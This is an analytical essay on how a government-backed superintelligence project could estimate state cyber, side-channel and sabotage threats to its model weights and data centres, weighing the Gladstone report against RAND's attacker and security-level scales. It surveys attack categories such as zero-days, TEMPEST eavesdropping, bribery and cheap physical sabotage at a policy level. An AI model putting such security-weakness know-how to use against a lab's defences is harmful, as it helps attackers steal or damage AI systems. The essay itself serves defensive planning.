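# Estimating state cyber and side-channel threats to a government-backed superintelligence project

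## What has to be estimated, and for what kind of project

In a government-backed superintelligence project, a state would pay for, direct or protect the building of AI systems that surpass the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. Foreign intelligence services would have strong reasons to steal from such a project, spy on it or damage it. Its builders would therefore need a threat model, a statement of which attackers, goals and methods the project must defend against and which it need not.

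The project's planners would need a threat estimate early. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) stresses that secure buildings and specialised hardware take years to plan and buy. The abilities of foreign intelligence services are mostly secret and change during that time, so planners have to choose defences based on an estimate that nobody can yet check.

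### From a proposed "Manhattan Project" to the Super Intelligence Force

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, put the idea of a government-backed project on the official agenda in its annual report of 19 November 2024. MeriTalk reported that the top item among its 32 nonbinding recommendations was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission used the term AGI, but it described systems that would match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. Axios (2025), which interviewed the Commission's vice chair and another commissioner, described the annual report as a roadmap for Congress.

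A state could run the project in its own laboratory, as the United States did at Los Alamos in the 1940s, or leave the research with private companies and supply money, guarded sites, staff vetting and warnings from its intelligence agencies. If the work stays with companies, the project inherits their employees, suppliers and offices, along with any access that foreign intelligence services already have to them.

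Two developments of autumn 2026 could be mistaken for the start of such a project. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a voluntary, two-page text with four layers of control: a company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, no common government-appointed auditor. It addresses models that misbehave, for instance by breaking into outside systems. The long passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* contain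 no promise to guard the models against foreign theft.

The accord's name can be confusing. On the day of the signing, Trump issued an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows and calls for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. This is the government's preferred term for advanced AI in general, as Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out, and not an accepted technical category. In the security debate, superintelligence still has its older, narrower meaning of systems beyond the best human minds.

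On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group answers to the president and his chief of staff. It coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not operate as a research laboratory. Frudd reported for The Epoch Times that at its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force outlined a plan for implementing the accord, asked the president's council of science advisers for a risk study and set up committees.

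None of this puts the state in charge of building or guarding a superintelligence. But Clayton's appointment is relevant to who might estimate the threat, because he heads the intelligence agencies, which hold whatever secret information the United States has about foreign hackers and eavesdroppers. After the Force's first meeting, he told CNBC that both companies and the government "need to be wary" of espionage, and named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with significant technical capability.

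### What an attacker could take, and how

The main target is the model weights, the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. They are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, leading models of that time. A thief who copies the weights pays none of this. The thief can then use the model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring, given computers to run it on and knowledge of its basic structure, which the weights themselves may reveal.

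Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stealing know-how, such as a training method, doesn't give the thief a working model. It gives them the means to build better models, but only if they have enough computers, data and engineers. But a person can carry a method out in their head or reveal it in a careless conversation, whereas weights fill terabytes, and that size makes exfiltration (moving stolen data out of the place where it is protected) easier to notice and block.

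Many attacks begin with a flaw in software. Once the maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch, which protects customers who install it from that attack. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about and has therefore had zero days to fix. States invest heavily in finding zero-days in widely used programs because one such flaw can give them access to many targets.

The traditional protection for the most sensitive systems is an air gap, which separates a network from every outside network. No cable or radio link connects it to the internet, so a remote attacker cannot simply log in. Thiergart and colleagues would put an AI laboratory's development, training and internal use of its most sensitive models on such a network, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave the innermost part. An air gap still leaves risks from devices that people carry in and out, and from equipment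 that someone may have tampered with on its way from the supplier.

Machines can also leak information without a network connection. A chip draws slightly more or less power depending on the data it handles, and the changing currents give off faint radio waves. The time a calculation takes and the sound of the equipment can also vary with the data. A side channel is any such physical effect or timing difference that reveals information. An eavesdropper with the right instruments may be able to reconstruct the data from these signals, although how much data, and from how far away, is sharply disputed. TEMPEST is the US government's name for studying the signals that equipment leaks and protecting against them, including by shielding rooms with metal and filtering the power supply.

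### RAND's two scales

People in this debate mostly compare attackers and defences using two scales from a 2024 RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. One classifies attacking operations by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and the other classifies protection by security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each security level should withstand operations at the operational capacity level with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker definitions unchanged in 2026.

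| Operational capacity | Size of the operation, at most | What the attackers start with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
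| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has far smaller means | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access | SL3 can likely thwart syndicates and insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
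| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, and state resources | SL5 could plausibly thwart most of them |

OC5 is the class that a superintelligence project has to consider. RAND uses it for the handful of operations that the world's most capable states rank highest. It covers operations up to roughly the strength of 1,000 people who spend years on the task, with a total budget of up to $1 billion for that one operation. Their experience and expertise are years ahead of the public state of the art in a variety of professions, including cybersecurity, the recruitment of human sources and physical operations. They start with infrastructure and access that their state has developed over decades, and they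 can use state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

The phrase about the public state of the art makes the definition awkward to apply. An outsider can picture a thousand engineers and a billion dollars much more easily than the engineers' unpublished knowledge, and a designer who wants to stop them has to guess at that knowledge.

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, or most of them. For SL5, it says only that one "could plausibly" claim this. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues, whose task force includes security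 staff from AI companies, want to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

### Four quantities inside one number

RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in money, skill, manpower, infrastructure and prior access, and that it combines these into a single scale. That is convenient for a checklist, but in an argument about one particular project it hides where people disagree. The threat has four components: the adversary's methods, how highly it ranks this target, the access it already has, and whether it wants to steal, watch or sabotage.

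Methods get most of the attention because they are the most secret and technical part of the estimate. The questions include how many unused zero-days a service has and whether it can read a chip's emissions through a wall. Even certain answers would not establish how much danger the project is in, because a service that has these tools still has to decide to use them against the project.

The gap between OC4 and OC5 shows how much depends on that decision. By RAND's definitions, the leading cyber nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 operations only in a handful of cases. Suppose two analysts agree on every method that a rival service possesses. One expects a superintelligence project to be among the service's few top targets, so she plans against an OC5 operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion. The other expects it to rank below nuclear forces and military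 command, and plans against an OC4 operation with 100 people and $10 million. Their estimates of the attacker's budget differ a hundredfold because they disagree about the project's ranking. Government backing probably raises that ranking, since a state that announces a race tells its rivals that it values the project.

Access can stand in for both money and skill. RAND places a disgruntled senior researcher in the same class as a criminal group of ten professionals because the researcher, despite having far fewer resources, is already inside. A foreign service that recruited an employee years ago, or that has leverage over a supplier, may never need to intercept the site's radio signals from a car park. Access is also especially hard to estimate from general knowledge of a country's abilities, because it depends on facts about individual people and pieces of equipment at one site, which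 the project's own security staff may not know.

An intelligence service that wants the weights must get terabytes of data out, while one that only wants to know how far along the project is may need only a microphone. In October 2026, American prosecutors accused a software engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in an office where staff often discussed government business, product plans and strategy. The charge is unproven, and Frudd names no government behind it. Sabotage doesn't require copying anything. An attacker might corrupt the training data or damage equipment that takes a year to replace. Thiergart and colleagues observe that states have an incentive either to acquire advanced AI or to prevent their rivals from acquiring it, and they base the choice of building standards on whether a laboratory fears only theft of weights and keys or sabotage as well. RAND's 2024 study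 covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights but not sabotage, so a site could meet a high security level on RAND's terms and still be poorly prepared for an attacker who only wants the project to fail.

The four components also influence one another. A service that has ranked a target highly for ten years will have spent those years building methods and access for it. An estimate that is accurate today can therefore be wrong by the time the project finishes its most valuable model.

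Even the experts whom RAND consulted disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. There are three views in the wider dispute over how large the threat is and who can judge it. One is that only intelligence agencies can make the estimate, because the deciding facts are secret and reach a project only through a classified channel, such as a cleared briefing or a secret annex. Another is that experts without access to secrets can reach a usable estimate by structured judgement, working from public cases and from what physics and engineering allow. The third is that people overstate the exotic part of the threat, and that a project should worry more about ordinary theft through bribed employees, stolen passwords and neglected software.

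## The view that only intelligence agencies can judge the threat

Jeremie and Edouard Harris make the fullest case for this view in *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025). The brothers founded Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and national security. They take no side on whether the United States should start a national superintelligence project, but examine what it would take to protect one. They state that only "the U.S. national security and intelligence communities", supported by private-sector experts retained at leading chip-design, data-centre and AI companies, can "estimate the actual extent of the TEMPEST and cyber threats" that the project would face.

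The Harrises want the intelligence agencies to lead, but to work with outside experts. An estimate needs both a chip designer's knowledge of how a chip behaves and an intelligence officer's knowledge of what a foreign service can do with that behaviour. Outside experts could not produce the estimate without the agencies.

Later the brothers make the broader claim that only intelligence, defence and national security agencies can find and fix AI data centres' most serious vulnerabilities to attacks by states, because only these agencies have the secret data and the experience of carrying out and defending against such operations. Besides estimates of the threat of theft, this claim covers sabotage and repairs.

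### How the Harrises gathered their evidence

The Harrises worked for 12 months and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, people who had run hacking campaigns for governments, researchers and executives at the top AI laboratories, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a data centre that housed a large cloud company's AI machines, along with intelligence professionals and veterans of "Tier 1" special forces, the most selective military units. The veterans looked at the building as attackers would, and wanted to know who had made the fire alarms and which company had won the construction contract. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the brothers for The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Securing Superintelligence*, credits them with going to such sites instead of only reading and theorising.

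Readers outside government can see only part of what the Harrises found. Rows of asterisks replace many passages, and the Harrises randomised the length of the gaps, presumably to stop anyone guessing the missing words from their length. In several places they offer to brief readers in person. The brothers told TIME, which saw a redacted copy before the release, that an unredacted version had circulated inside the Trump White House. The White House did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

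### Why the agencies would have to come in at the design stage

The argument starts from the Harrises' view that rival states "almost certainly" have highly classified methods and tools for hacking and for eavesdropping on equipment. An intelligence service that finds a new way into a machine has a strong reason to hide it, because targets that knew about it would defend against it.

If only intelligence agencies can judge the threat, the people who build data centres don't know what attacks they face. Cloud companies, chip designers and AI laboratories can learn from attacks that someone has detected and described, but the Harrises hold that states use more advanced methods than these companies can know about. At the time of their report, intelligence agencies were not regularly briefing the laboratories on threats. The government also classifies the standards for protecting equipment against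 TEMPEST attacks, so a company cannot look up how much shielding is enough.

The Harrises think that ignorance matters because a project mostly can't correct its mistakes later. Protecting a data centre against leaking signals means, among other things, keeping the servers away from its inner and outer walls, which changes the footprint of the whole campus. Construction can take well over a year. Chips have even longer lead times, and in early 2025 manufacturers were already settling the designs of AI chips for 2026 and beyond. An AI security expert who often works with the leading laboratories told the brothers that even SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. Edouard Harris warned in TIME that the country could end up with dozens of data centres that are "essentially stranded assets" because nobody could upgrade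 them to the necessary level.

From this the Harrises conclude that the agencies must take part in designing the buildings and the chips from the beginning. A former military security specialist told them that he wouldn't consider an AI chip safe from states "unless the NSA or CIA is involved in designing them". (The NSA, or National Security Agency, is the American service that intercepts communications and protects government systems.)

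Much depends on whether a project can add protection later. If it can, it could begin with public knowledge and improve its defences as secret warnings arrive. The Harrises know of several teams studying whether an existing data centre can be brought up to the required standard, and the teams' preliminary answer is no. But the brothers also ask the government to fund experimental refits, and they accept that it will have to refit key sites in a hurry if it recognises the need late. The claim that refitting won't work is more convincing for chips and the layout of buildings, which are expensive to change once they exist, than for guards, staff vetting, software and many physical add-ons.

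How much new building is needed is also in dispute. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in a laboratory needs no direct access to the full weights of its best model, so SL5 rules would apply only to small groups. The Harrises want to move the research itself, including work on algorithms, to new sites far from cities. The agencies would have to advise on nearly everything under the Harrises' plan, but only on the secure storage of the weights and the few people with access to it under Nevo's.

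### The cheap-sabotage estimate

The best-known figure in the Harrises' report comes from the data-centre tour. One of the special forces veterans judged that a strike could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The brothers asked the site's head of security how long it would take to restart the facility. "A year? Six months at least," he replied. From these two answers, they estimated that an attacker could spend $20,000 to $30,000 and put a $2 billion facility out of use for more than six months.

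Repairs would take so long because many critical components are on back-order for years, and Chinese firms make most or all of the supply of some of them. If the United States and China were racing towards superintelligence, China would have little reason to speed up the delivery of replacements. The Harrises write that every widely cited assessment they know of had overlooked this threat. That is true of RAND's 2024 study, which leaves out sabotage.

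The estimate relies on what a veteran and a security manager said about one site. The veteran assumed that the attackers already had all the necessary parts, and his price presumably leaves out the years of training that people like him needed. The comparison with $2 billion is also a little misleading, since a data centre left idle for six months loses six months of work, not its whole value. But the conclusion would hold even if the attack cost a hundred times as much, because $2 million or $3 million is still well within RAND's $10 million limit for a standard OC4 operation.

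The Harrises add that the weakness is easy to fix, at a cost of a few hundred thousand dollars. Leaving it unfixed is therefore hard to defend, whatever the exact odds of an attack.

Former operators noticed the problem during a visit because they had spent their careers attacking things. They needed access to the building and a trained eye, and nothing in the Harrises' account suggests that they consulted a secret file. People keep that experience when they leave government, and companies can hire them. The brothers recommend that new data-centre projects bring in people who have carried out such operations for states. The episode is good evidence that ordinary builders miss things a state would see, but it does little to support the broader claim that only agencies can find the most serious weaknesses, because a private firm and a group of veterans found this one.

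### Weak defences and hidden abilities

Several of the Harrises' witnesses discuss the defences rather than the attackers. A former cyber operative of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, called reaching SL5 "really hard" and said that even people who understand cybersecurity and have read RAND's proposals underestimate the difficulty. Another operative judged today's AI clusters "not even close to being close" and knew of no ultra-secure project of that size. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together could have let someone steal the weights of the company's most valuable model. He said that the security teams and management had been warned about both, but that the flaws stayed open for months. OpenAI told TIME that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated".

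If these accounts are accurate, the laboratories have serious security problems, but people outside the intelligence agencies can discover them. An employee can report an unrepaired flaw or a hired tester can find one, and neither needs secret knowledge of foreign services to see that it is dangerous. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reached a similar judgement to the Harrises about the size of the danger, citing only public facts. He reminded TIME that criminal gangs had hacked Nvidia, the chip company, and obtained intellectual property, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable than those gangs.

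The case for the agencies is strongest when the threat is an ability no outsider has seen. The Harrises, for instance, report that people told them of ways to tamper with equipment in transit from the factory, for spying or destruction, but they don't describe these methods. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from mining to installation. He took this standard from other programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction, and the Harrises concede that a project would have to weigh it against speed.

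Side channels are the other example. The brothers first give the common view that leaking signals carry too little data for an eavesdropper to copy a model's weights, though they might reveal a key that unlocks the weights. They then write that the technology "may be far more advanced than is widely recognized". After several lines of redacted text, they judge it "plausible" that some hostile states have side-channel attacks that could allow them to extract weights directly "under certain conditions". The only indication they felt free to share was a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model from the power use of its hardware, which falls well short of copying a large model's weights.

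The Harrises describe the theft of weights by side channel only as "plausible", and they attach no probability to it. Their sentence is about some states, attacks that could work, and conditions that the public text leaves unstated. They use much stronger language elsewhere, writing that China has "almost certainly" penetrated the leading American laboratories and that secret methods "almost certainly" exist. They have not claimed that any state probably can steal weights this way, or that any state has.

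A planner might still defend against a merely plausible attack, because the weights of a superintelligence would be so valuable and the shielding so hard to add later. The planner would have to weigh the threat against the cost of protection and decide how much risk to accept. Someone who reads "plausible" as "likely" would skip that step. The Harrises describe redesigning a data centre against TEMPEST attacks as much more expensive than the fix for cheap sabotage, but they don't give a price.

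### Anonymous sources and redacted grounds

Almost all of the Harrises' sources are anonymous. A reader can't find out whether the Mossad veteran ever worked on this kind of target, whether two quotations come from the same person, or how many of the 100 interviewees disagreed. The brothers do sometimes print dissent. In a footnote, one former OpenAI researcher rejects their suggestion that managers misjudge the danger of espionage, and guesses that the managers understand it and don't care. But they don't report how many interviewees held each view on the strength of foreign side-channel attacks, which is the most important question here.

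The Harrises could also benefit from their own advice. They recommend that the government and its security veterans play a larger part in AI, and their firm's business is advising the government. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reported that the State Department commissioned Gladstone's earlier report, of March 2024, and that Mark Beall, a co-founder and former chief executive of the firm, said he had been head of AI policy at the Defense Department. That earlier report had already prompted doubts about its method. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) notes that the firm had asked a handful of technical sources for the odds that AI would have "global and irreversible effects", and the outside expert saw a lot of hype but a good plan.

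The same ties may explain why people talked. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) attributes the report's "extraordinary inside access" to the firm's probable relationship with the federal government. Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on the harm done by excessive government secrecy, accepts the report's findings despite its many gaps. He repeats the $20,000 figure and the power-use demonstration but tests neither independently, so his account isn't a second source for them.

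The Harrises have a serious reply. If a foreign service really can do something alarming, the people who know about it have promised to keep it secret and could go to prison for describing it. A description could also help other attackers copy the method. The Harrises say their sources asked them to withhold the details of the sabotage attack for this reason. An honest investigation of secret threats would therefore produce anonymous witnesses and redacted pages, and anyone who insists on open proof rules out every such threat in advance.

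The reply is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't turn the redactions into evidence, because a mistaken or exaggerated report would look the same from outside. A reader who knows only that the grounds are secret has no reason to raise or lower an estimate by much. Someone with clearance and no stake in the answer could help by reading the unredacted text and stating publicly how well it supports the word "plausible". Such a check became possible when the full version circulated in the White House, but no public result has come of it.

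The Harrises' own practice also conflicts with their central claim, which leaves no room for estimates by people outside government. They are outside government themselves, yet in one footnote they suspect that somebody has already broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption, or that the national security agencies expect this to happen very soon. They say that they have no private information about it and rely on recent public statements by parts of the US government. They could reasonably answer that an outsider may notice a danger without being able to measure it, but that is a narrower claim than their central one.

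Official estimates can also be wrong, and the Harrises give an example from energy. In December 2024 the Department of Energy told them that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power at a single site within the next couple of years. After talking to people who were installing large gas turbines, the brothers concluded that three to five gigawatts was possible with them. Their best guess is that the officials had considered only low-carbon sources. If the estimate was wrong, the error probably came from an unstated assumption, and private practitioners corrected it. Intelligence agencies' record on secret capabilities would need to be examined separately.

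The agencies also lack much of the information needed to judge the threat. The Harrises complain that the government doesn't know how capable the laboratories' newest models are, and a former researcher told them that companies try to crack down on staff whom they suspect of talking to officials. An agency that doesn't know what a laboratory has will find it hard to judge how highly a rival ranks that laboratory as a target. The agencies probably have the best view of a foreign service's methods, and they may have sources who know its priorities, but they have no such advantage in knowing what access an attacker already has at a particular site. The claim that only they can judge is therefore much easier to defend for secret methods than for the threat as a whole.

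### Before and after Gladstone

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had brought a related argument to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, lists what the public already knew about state attackers. They had got into an air-gapped nuclear weapons programme and taken 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. They and less advanced groups found dozens of zero-days a year, which took seven years on average to detect. Aschenbrenner expected much worse once foreign governments understood what AI could do, with billions of dollars, thousands of employees and perhaps special forces directed at a few companies.

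Aschenbrenner concluded that security on this level "will only be possible with government help". He cited an unnamed senior security expert, who estimated that even after a complete private crash programme, China would probably still be able to steal the weights if that were its first priority, and that only something like a government project could push the chance below 10 percent. Aschenbrenner argued that companies lack government powers, such as the authority to vet staff intensively and to threaten leakers with prison. He also wrote that private firms lack the NSA's expertise on attacks by states.

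Aschenbrenner set ordinary economic espionage apart more clearly than the Harrises do. He thought private companies could probably defend themselves against it if they tried, and he pointed to trading firms that keep valuable secrets even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. He also admitted that without a clearance he couldn't properly describe what full security would require, and he referred readers to RAND's study as the best public source. He argued mainly that the state must do the defending. Whether outsiders can estimate the threat is a separate question, and he built his own case from public incidents.

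Some critics object to the effects of such arguments. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his account helps bring about the dangerous contest between nations that it describes. If so, an estimate of the threat can increase it by leading rival intelligence services to make AI a higher-priority target. Labenz accepts the weaknesses that the Harrises found but, unlike supporters of the race, sees their number and the large sacrifices needed to fix them as a reason to avoid a national project and try to rebuild trust with China.

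Former officials took the argument to Congress in 2026. David Feith, now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, testified to the House Intelligence Committee in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories face states with "capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match". He asked for lasting channels through which the government could share classified threat information with the laboratories and help them vet staff. He also said the government has no systematic way of recognising when a young company becomes important enough for foreign spies to target. In July, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials had told the same committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Agencies may therefore be late to look at the right target even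 if only they have the secrets needed to judge the threat.

Intelligence agencies can share some of their judgements with people who lack clearances. In 2026, for example, the NSA, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the advisory describes the companies' tactics, lists warning signs and sets out what AI firms should monitor. Distillation leaves traces in the firms' own customer accounts, so the agencies could discuss it openly with little risk. They had no reason to mention side channels in an advisory on distillation, so the omission isn't evidence of whether side channels worry them.

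*America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that no one is likely to secure today's complex AI systems without deliberate intervention by the US government. But it recommends "soft collaboration", with public officials inside the major laboratories and, where appropriate, security clearances for private employees. It also expresses hope for AI security start-ups with deeper expertise in their field than the public sector can develop. On this view, companies would contribute knowledge that the agencies lack, and the agencies would no longer estimate the threat alone.

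## The view that open experts can make a usable estimate

People who favour open estimates accept that outsiders can't look up what a foreign intelligence service is able to do. But they point out that a planner needs to know only which kinds of attack to defend against and roughly how strong an attacker to expect, not every secret method. Experts in companies and government each know part of the answer, and a structured procedure can combine what they know and record where they disagree. Anyone can then check and dispute the result, which nobody outside government can do with a secret estimate.

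RAND's 2024 study of model weights is the main example of such an estimate, and most later work builds on it. RAND had a political reason to publish its estimate. AI companies write their own threat models in private, and one security team's "idiosyncratic view" could have consequences far beyond the company. Officials who want to question a company about its defences need a scale that both sides understand.

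### How RAND made its estimate

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them as senior information security staff and six in other senior jobs. Six were government national security personnel who specialised in information security, and another six were prominent figures in the security industry. The rest were two specialists in insider threats and four independent AI experts who had once worked at leading AI organisations.

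Almost a fifth of the interviewees worked on national security for the government, and some of them presumably knew secrets that influenced their answers. "Open" is therefore a better description of the published result than of the panel. The AI companies' staff know best how a laboratory works, but they have a stake in how much security others expect of their employers.

The researchers next listed 38 ways to steal model weights, which they call attack vectors. These fall into nine categories that range from malicious code and stolen passwords to break-ins, compromised suppliers and recruited employees. RAND included an attack if there was evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that real cases existed but that the evidence wasn't public. RAND needed this last condition for a few advanced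 methods that some states use.

Accepting testimony lets an open estimate include secret knowledge. An official can confirm that a certain kind of attack happens without describing a particular operation. Readers can't check such testimony, just as they can't check the Harrises' anonymous sources. Asking for several witnesses protects against one person's mistake, but it helps less if they all heard the same false story.

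The experts then estimated how feasible each attack was for each of the five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5. RAND drew up tentative scores from their first answers, asked the experts to correct them, and later held workshops where the experts could debate in person. The published scores are rough, rounded averages. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than strict averages because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

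Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This saved time, but it makes it hard to tell whether an expert who didn't comment on the side-channel score agreed with it or knew nothing about the subject. Experts who are shown a tentative score may also give estimates closer to it than they would have given on their own.

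RAND ignored claims that known facts contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers couldn't carry out an attack when several of them had already done so. Such evidence mostly corrects scores that are too low, because one documented attack proves that the attack is possible, but a lack of documented attacks proves very little when the attackers work in secret.

### What a score means

The scores run from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND defines this as the chance that a single operation using that attack succeeds against a single target, an average technology company with only the commonplace protections of SL1. If an attack is aimed at a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the company has that defence.

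An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if many steps remain. The chance also takes in whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk, and it describes the most capable actor in each class. RAND gave these scores to seven of the 38 attacks:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
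| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale (a ready supply) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels, including TEMPEST attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND's side-channel score of 3 at OC5 means that a state's top-priority operation has a 40 to 60 percent chance of using a side channel to get closer to an ordinary company's weights, for instance by picking up an encryption key. It isn't the chance of copying the weights themselves from leaking signals, which is the attack that the Harrises call plausible. An expert could agree with RAND's score and still think the Harrises' attack impossible.

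Side channels also rank near the bottom for the strongest attackers, OC5. At that level, 20 of the 38 attacks score 5, including every human intelligence attack. Only military takeover and backdoors deliberately planted in access control systems score lower than side channels.

These figures don't directly give the risk to a superintelligence project. The project would have much better protection than an SL1 company, so each attack would be less likely to succeed, but it would also attract more attempts. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. If each attack has a 10 percent chance of success, which falls within the lowest score, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Real attempts on one site aren't independent, because a defence that stops one will often stop the next, but a planner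 still shouldn't treat a score of 1 as "safe".

These scores are also hard to check against events, because a company may never learn that someone stole its weights, or how.

### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts gave similar answers about ordinary hacking, such as running malicious code, stealing passwords and getting round access controls, but very different answers about break-ins, compromised suppliers, recruited employees and unusual ways of reaching data or networks. Their opinions varied especially widely on side channels and on direct access to zero-days at scale, though they mostly agreed on the rest of the category that includes zero-days. For every kind of attack, they agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

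Most of the experts agreed that they were very uncertain about attacks specific to AI systems. They also generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

The experts' answers offer some encouragement to supporters of the intelligence agencies. The experts agreed about methods with many public cases and disagreed about those that few attackers use or academics seldom study, as one would expect if the missing facts are secret. But their answers also varied on break-ins and recruitment, which don't depend on exotic technology. Many computer security specialists have never run an informant or planned a burglary, and a project could partly make up for this by hiring people who have.

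An average hides this kind of disagreement. Suppose ten experts score side channels at OC5. Five answer 1 because they think the signals are too weak to use, and five answer 5 because of something they have seen or heard at work. The average is 3, or a 40 to 60 percent chance, which none of them believes. The average would be the same if all ten had answered 3.

For a single attack, the average is still a reasonable guide. A planner who trusts both groups equally, and takes 10 percent and 90 percent as the middle of their ranges, should expect a 50 percent chance of success. For repeated attacks, a split between experts gives a different result from a true 50 percent chance per attempt. If each of five independent attempts has a 50 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. If the experts are split, the chance of at least one success in five attempts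 is 41 percent if the sceptics are right, and success is practically certain if the others are right. Weighting these two possibilities equally gives about 70 percent.

The split also affects what the planner should do next. Asking more experts will add little if everybody says 3. But if half say 1 and half say 5, one group is badly wrong, and an experiment or a witness with the right clearance might show which. RAND helpfully names the attacks on which opinions varied most, but a count of the answers for each attack would have been more useful.

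### Turning the scores into requirements

RAND assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 for the attack it counters. Individual zero-days score 2 at OC2, so defences against them begin at SL2. Side channels don't score above 1 until OC4, so defences against them begin at SL4. Eight other attacks score above 1 only at OC4 or OC5, among them armed break-ins and the planting of a spy among job candidates. (RAND's text gives the total, including side channels, as eight, but its table has nine.) RAND then adjusted the levels with more expert advice, partly to add layers in case one fails.

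This rule makes the estimate more reliable than the individual scores. A site that aims for SL5 needs protection against side channels whether the true score at OC5 is 2, 3 or 5. The experts' disagreement about the strongest attackers therefore has little effect on whether to shield the building, but it has a large effect on how heavily to shield it. Scores from 1 to 5 aren't enough to decide that, because an engineer has to know how much weaker a signal must be by the time it reaches the outer wall.

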